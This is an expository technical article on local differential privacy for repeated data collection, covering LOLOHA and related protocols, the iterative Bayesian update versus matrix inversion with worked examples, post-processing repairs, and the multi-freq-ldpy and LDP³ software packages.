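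The paper reports that LOLOHA reduces long-run privacy loss by "15 to 25 orders of magnitude", which should read 15 to 25 times. In the synthetic data, a person's value changes about 30 times, which leads to about 30 stored results under RAPPOR or L-OSUE and two under BiLOLOHA. The privacy losses are therefore about 30ε∞ and 2ε∞, a ratio of 15. The ratio could not exceed 180 on that dataset even if everyone went through all 360 values.

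The experiments also tested how well a collector could detect changes in users' values under dBitFlipPM. When devices reported all the bits, the collector detected every change for essentially every user. This is expected without a fresh round of randomisation, because a report changes only when the value moves to another bucket, and two independently randomised rows of that many bits almost never match. dBitFlipPM with all bits had the best accuracy in the table, but that accuracy is of little use to a collector who wants to protect people whose data change.

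In October 2024, Marreiras Neto, Duarte Neto and colleagues at the Federal University of Ceará in Brazil published an independent comparison, *Locally Differentially Private and Consistent Frequency Estimation of Longitudinal Data*. They tested six of the protocols on four datasets and gave detailed results for ε∞ = 2.5 and ε₁ = 1. On location data from 100 people, the mean squared error before any clean-up was 0.0248 for L-OSUE, 0.0277 for OLOLOHA and 0.0316 for BiLOLOHA. The last two errors are 12% and 27% higher than L-OSUE's, almost exactly as the variance formulas predict. On a personality-test dataset, they were 9% and 20% higher. On the other two datasets, all the protocols except L-GRR had nearly the same error.

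Marreiras Neto and colleagues rated L-OSUE and OLOLOHA the best of the six. They found L-OSUE more stable but noted that OLOLOHA uses less of the privacy budget over time. They advised against only L-GRR, whose raw error on the location data was about 91,000, even though a share can't exceed 1. Loose calibration probably explains much of that error. Their 2026 paper extends the comparison from simple frequencies to range queries and to finding frequent items and combinations of items, using LOLOHA's weaker guarantee throughout.

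### The drawbacks of a permanent hash function

The collector needs the sender's hash function to interpret a report. If devices draw their functions from a very large family, each function is practically unique and works as a permanent identifier, even if the reports arrive without names. This reintroduces the tracking that RAPPOR's second round was meant to prevent. The privacy bound doesn't reflect this problem, because the choice of function is independent of the person's data. The small shared pool of functions that Cormode, Maddock and Maple proposed for OLH would help here too, because many people would have the same function.

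A LOLOHA user also keeps the same hash function from one survey to the next, so an unlucky draw is permanent, whereas someone who draws a new function each time can have better luck later. With four possible values and two cells, there is a one in eight chance that the function puts a person's value in a cell by itself, so that the stored result points either to that value alone or to the other three. There is an equal chance that all four values share a cell and the reports reveal nothing. *Don't Hash Me Like That* (2025) examines this kind of unfairness in OLH. The formal guarantee holds for every hash function, but some people get much more protection than it requires and others get little more than the minimum.

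For large domains, the extra protection can be considerable. In *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, Arcolezi and Gambs audited hashing without noise for questions with 25 to 200 possible values. With two cells, the measured loss stayed below 1, because the attacker still had to guess among roughly half the values. This suggests that BiLOLOHA still offers some protection in the long run, when the collector has averaged out the fresh noise and knows the stored cell. It isn't an LDP guarantee, since a noiseless hash rules out every value in the other cell.

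Other recent work deals with threats that LOLOHA was not designed to stop. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained Manipulation Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Data Streams*, study fake users who send valid-looking reports to distort the estimates over time. LDP does not prevent this because it is designed to protect people from the collector. Gürsoy and Simitçioğlu (2026), in *Privacy risks of continuous location sharing under local differential privacy*, develop inference attacks and defences for people who keep sharing their location. Patterns in time matter a great deal in this setting because a person's current location is a good predictor of their next one.

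In *Local Differential Privacy for Evolving Data*, the privacy loss grows with the number of times the population's distribution changes, rather than with each person's changes or the number of collections. This suits a population whose distribution is stable even though individuals' values keep changing, which is where RAPPOR and L-OSUE do worst. The method assumes that users fall into groups, but the collector doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. LOLOHA doesn't rely on this assumption and produces a new estimate at every collection, but its guarantee doesn't cover the timing of individual changes.

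## Recovering the frequencies, and the released software

Every estimate so far comes from matrix inversion (MI), which can return impossible frequencies. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and GRR reports the true one with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.25. Even if nobody holds answer C, about 25% of people will report it. If only 20% report it, MI subtracts the expected 25%, divides by p − q = 0.25 and gives C a frequency of −20%. Negative estimates occur most often with rare answers and small populations.

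The collector can correct the estimates afterwards or use an estimator that never produces negative ones, such as the iterative Bayesian update (IBU). Both are post-processing and leave the privacy guarantee intact.

### How the iterative Bayesian update works

IBU starts from a guess, usually that every answer is equally common. Using Bayes' rule, the collector works out how probable each true answer is for each report, assuming that the guess is right. The average of these probabilities over all the reports becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the guess stops changing. With s(y) for the share of people who report y, the rule is

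new f(v) = Σ_y s(y) × [f(v) Pr(y | v) / Σ_u f(u) Pr(y | u)].

Take a yes-or-no question with p = 0.75, where 70% of people report "yes" and 30% report "no". If the starting guess is 50% for each, someone who reports "yes" has a 0.75 chance of truly holding it, and someone who reports "no" has a 0.25 chance. The new estimate for "yes" is

0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6.

With 0.6 as the guess, the two chances rise to 0.818 and 0.333, and the estimate rises to 0.673. The next estimate is 0.724, and the estimates converge to 0.9. MI gives 0.9 in one step, since (0.7 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.9. IBU is slow in this example because, near the limit, each round closes only about 11% of the remaining gap.

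If 78% of people had reported "yes", MI would have estimated the true shares at 106% and −6%. IBU's estimates always lie between 0% and 100% because they are averages of probabilities, so its estimate for "yes" would approach 100%.

The limit is the maximum likelihood estimate, the distribution that makes the observed reports most probable. For GRR, it equals MI's estimate whenever MI returns no negative frequencies. When MI does return negative frequencies, the result depends on how the collector repairs them. The table continues the example with three answers, where 50% of people report A, 30% B and 20% C.

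| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI, unrepaired | 100% | 20% | −20% |
| Set negatives to zero, then rescale | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Set negatives to zero, then subtract equally | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| IBU | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0% |

IBU's estimate falls between the two repaired MI estimates. Under GRR with only two possible answers, all three estimates are equal, so IBU can't improve on repaired MI in that case.

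Dakshi Agrawal and Charu Aggarwal proposed the method in 2001 as a case of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical technique for incomplete data. Its name came from a 2005 paper by Rakesh Agrawal, Srikant and Thomas. In *Full Convergence of the Iterative Bayesian Update* (2019), ElSalamouny and Palamidessi found several errors in the original theory. For example, its convergence proof assumed that no estimated frequency ends up at zero, which is often untrue of real data. They proved convergence without this assumption. They also extended IBU to populations where each person can choose their own protocol and privacy budget, and change them during the collection.

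IBU can converge without recovering the true distribution. In one of their counterexamples, people whose true answer is the middle of three report each answer with probability 1/3. People whose true answer is the first report the three with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and these are reversed for people whose true answer is the last. If everyone's true answer is the middle one, the reports are the same on average as if the population were split evenly between the first and last, so no amount of data can distinguish the two cases. In *On the Consistency and Performance of the Iterative Bayesian Update*, ElSalamouny and Palamidessi (2025) give conditions that rule this out and prove that GRR and the one-time form of RAPPOR meet them. With either mechanism, IBU's estimate therefore approaches the true distribution as the number of users grows.

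### How much accuracy it adds

Arcolezi, Cerna and Palamidessi (2023) made the broadest comparison with MI in *On the Utility Gain of Iterative Bayesian Update*. They tested fourteen protocols, seven for one-time and seven for repeated collection, on five synthetic distributions and on US income data. The domains had 2, 50, 100 or 200 values, the populations had 20,000 or 100,000 users, and ε was 1, 2 or 4. They simulated only the first report for the repeated-collection protocols. The MI baseline set negative estimates to zero and rescaled the rest, as in the second row of the table above.

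On average, IBU cut the mean squared error by 24% for the one-time protocols and by 23% for the others. The table shows the average reductions by type of data, with GRR and its longitudinal version, L-GRR, listed separately.

| Data | GRR | L-GRR | All one-time | All longitudinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1% | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Exponential | 16% | 4% | 22% | 19% |
| Uniform | 0% | 36% | 24% | 26% |
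| Poisson | 39% | 5% | 38% | 34% |
| Triangular | 0% | 28% | 17% | 18% |
| US incomes | 31% | 4% | 36% | 31% |
| Average | 14% | 15% | 24% | 23% |

These averages overstate the benefit, because Arcolezi and colleagues counted any setting where IBU did worse as a gain of zero. If IBU halved the error in one setting and doubled it in another, the reported average would be a gain of 25%, when the true average is a loss of 25%. IBU did do worse in some settings. On the income data with 100 values, 20,000 users and ε = 1, it gave no improvement for local hashing with two cells.

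The results only partly support the abstract's recommendation to use IBU especially for small privacy budgets. Over all the distributions together, the gains rose as ε fell, but in the income test just mentioned, the average gain was largest at ε = 2 and smallest at ε = 1.

The paper attributes IBU's small gains on Gaussian and exponential data to the many frequencies at or near zero, which make estimation hard for both methods. But IBU gained the most on the Poisson data, which had a mean of 5 and so took only about twenty different values, leaving most of a 200-value domain empty.

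L-GRR's results need particular caution. Its first report has the same nominal budget as GRR's, so the paper expects the two to behave alike, yet their gains are nearly opposite. The excess noise in L-GRR's second round probably explains much of this. There may also be an error in the estimation. The paper gives the probabilities for the two rounds together as

p* = p₁p₂ + q₁q₂ and q* = p₁q₂ + q₁p₂.

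The printed formulas leave out reports that pass through a third value between the rounds, the same omission that causes the excess noise. The correct versions are p₁p₂ + (k − 1)q₁q₂ and p₁q₂ + q₁p₂ + (k − 2)q₁q₂. The probabilities of all possible reports must add up to one, but with the printed formulas they do so only for k = 2. For 100 values, ε∞ = 2 and ε₁ = 1, they add up to about 0.11. If the experiments used the printed values, IBU would have treated L-GRR's reports as far more informative than they are and produced histograms that were too flat. This would have lowered the measured error on uniform data, where L-GRR's gain was largest.

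Another limitation applies to every protocol except GRR and L-GRR, whose reports are single answers. Under unary encoding, a report is a row of k bits, so exact IBU has to consider 2^k possible reports. Arcolezi and colleagues instead used a k × k table of p* and q*, together with the number of reports compatible with each answer. This needs much less computation but ignores which 1s occur together. ElSalamouny and Palamidessi's version treats each row as a whole. They found IBU and MI about equally accurate for one-time RAPPOR, but they tested only ten possible values, so the result doesn't contradict IBU's larger gains on bigger domains.

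### Simpler repairs

Part of IBU's advantage may come from the choice of baseline, which sets negative estimates to zero and rescales the rest. *Post-Processing in Local Differential Privacy* (Khodaie, Balioglu and Gursoy, 2025) compares this method, called Norm-Mul, with six others across six protocols and six datasets. Norm-Sub subtracts an equal amount from each remaining estimate instead of rescaling, and Norm-Cut also sets small positive estimates to zero. The benchmark doesn't include IBU.

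The repairs helped most at small budgets. On the ages in the Adult dataset at ε = 0.5, Norm-Mul roughly halved the total absolute error. By ε = 4, repairing the estimates made little difference, whichever method was used. At ε = 1, Norm-Mul worked best on uniform data and Norm-Cut on sharply peaked data. On data with a few common values and a long tail of rare ones, Norm-Sub was usually best for domains of 64 to 512 values and Norm-Cut for 2,048.

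The choice of repair can matter about as much as the switch to IBU. Balioglu, Khodaie and Gursoy (2025) report each method's errors at ε = 1 in *LDP3*. With GRR, Norm-Sub's absolute error was 23% lower than Norm-Mul's on clicks from a Hungarian news site, but 8% higher on purchases from an electronics retailer. A collector who uses GRR could therefore try Norm-Sub before IBU, since Norm-Sub takes one quick pass and needs no stopping rule. A direct comparison of IBU with Norm-Sub and Norm-Cut on all fourteen protocols would show how much IBU's iterations improve accuracy.

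### Noise that depends on distance

IBU has a much clearer advantage under metric privacy, which is related to LDP and used for data such as ages and locations. Metric privacy allows distant values to be easier to tell apart than close ones, so a device can report an age near the true one instead of any age. For two values at distance d, the probabilities of producing the same report can differ by a factor of at most e^(λd).

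MI does badly here because people of neighbouring ages send any given report with nearly the same probability. ElSalamouny and Palamidessi used the geometric mechanism, in which the probability of a report falls by a constant factor with each year of distance from the true age. At λ = 0.05, inverting the table of probabilities estimates the share of people aged 40 as about 801 times the share who report 40, minus 400 times the combined share who report 39 or 41. With 10,000 people and about 1% of reports at each age, chance alone gives this estimate a standard error of roughly 100 percentage points, so correcting the negative estimates afterwards can't recover much.

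In their experiments with ages at λ = 0.1, MI with either repair needed data from about 3.2 million people to match IBU's accuracy with 1,000. They measured accuracy by how far probability must move along the age scale to turn the estimate into the true distribution. Under GRR at ε = 3, the estimators were about equally accurate at every population size.

IBU takes more computing time than MI, which multiplies the observed shares by a fixed table once. IBU does comparable work in every round, and the number of rounds is hard to predict. In one test with 20 possible values, it stopped after 10 rounds from a perfect starting guess and after 296 from a poor one. The starting guess had much less effect on the final accuracy, but it must give every answer some probability, because an answer that starts at zero stays at zero.

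### The multi-freq-ldpy package

The group's Python package, multi-freq-ldpy, covers most of the protocols described so far. Arcolezi and colleagues released it in 2022 under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use and modify it. It has four main modules:

- one attribute, collected once
- several attributes, collected once
- one attribute, collected repeatedly
- several attributes, collected repeatedly

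Each protocol has a client function, which randomises one person's data, and an aggregator function, which turns the reports into estimated frequencies. In the worked example for RS+FD, a million simulated people hold three attributes, each with four equally common values. The client function takes a person's record, the domain sizes, the number of attributes and ε = 1, and the aggregator returns three histograms. All twelve estimates lie between 24.4% and 25.5%, close to the true 25%.

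The ε in this example is RS+FD's nominal budget, so with three attributes, a guarantee of 1 for the whole record requires entering about 0.45.

Arcolezi and colleagues have since added the local hashing used in LOLOHA, an adaptive option that chooses between GRR and unary encoding, and IBU alongside MI. The package's list of methods for several attributes includes RS+FD but not RS+RFD, the improvement the group recommends.

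The package simulates data collection for research. Its true data and reports are in the same program, and a real collector would have to build the software that runs on people's devices and sends the reports. Repeated collection needs extra care because the client function in the RAPPOR example takes a true value and two budgets but no stored result. Calling it again for the same person would randomise the value afresh, which memoization is supposed to prevent.

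Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues also used the package in *On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness* (2023), which studies how randomised data affects machine learning. They randomised several sensitive attributes with GRR, trained classifiers on the result and tested them on the original data. They either randomised each attribute independently, with a share of the budget proportional to its domain size, or treated each combination of answers as a single value. One of their measures was the equal-opportunity gap, the difference between two groups in how often the model correctly identifies people with a positive outcome. On Compas, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida, the gap at ε = 4 was −0.09 with independent randomisation and −0.27 with the combined method. On Adult at ε = 8, the combined method did slightly better, with a gap of 0.38 against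 0.43. Makhlouf and colleagues attribute the reversal to stronger dependence among the sensitive attributes in Adult, but the two comparisons also differ in the budget and the number of attributes. At small budgets the methods had similar effects. Randomisation usually narrowed the gaps between groups, but it could also create one. In one version of the Adult task, the original model had similar false-positive rates for men and women, and training on randomised data made the rates diverge.

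### Maintenance and alternatives

According to the package's page, new versions will come out frequently, but development seems to have slowed. Arcolezi and colleagues released version 0.2.5 on 15 July 2023. Eleven months later it was still the latest version in the software index Ecosyste.ms, which listed one maintainer and 59 downloads in the previous month.

Several papers have their own code. The LOLOHA repository accompanies the work on repeated collection. The package borrows from it and from an earlier repository, ldp-protocols-mobility-cdrs. The 2023 comparison of IBU and MI is in the package's tutorials folder. ElSalamouny and Palamidessi released their IBU code in two GitLab repositories, ibu for the 2019 paper and cpriv for the 2025 one. Makhlouf and colleagues published their code as Impact_of_LDP_on_Fairness.

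LDP³, a toolkit that Balioglu and colleagues released in 2025, is better than multi-freq-ldpy for choosing a protocol and a post-processing method when each person answers one question once. It combines six protocols with seven post-processing methods and runs every combination from a single command. It can also split the work across processor threads, which cut the running time of many protocols to between a third and a half. Balioglu and colleagues write that multi-freq-ldpy contains no post-processing methods, but its IBU functions, added in 2023, do post-processing. Multi-freq-ldpy remains more useful for collecting several attributes or collecting data repeatedly, because LDP³ has no equivalent of its modules for those tasks.
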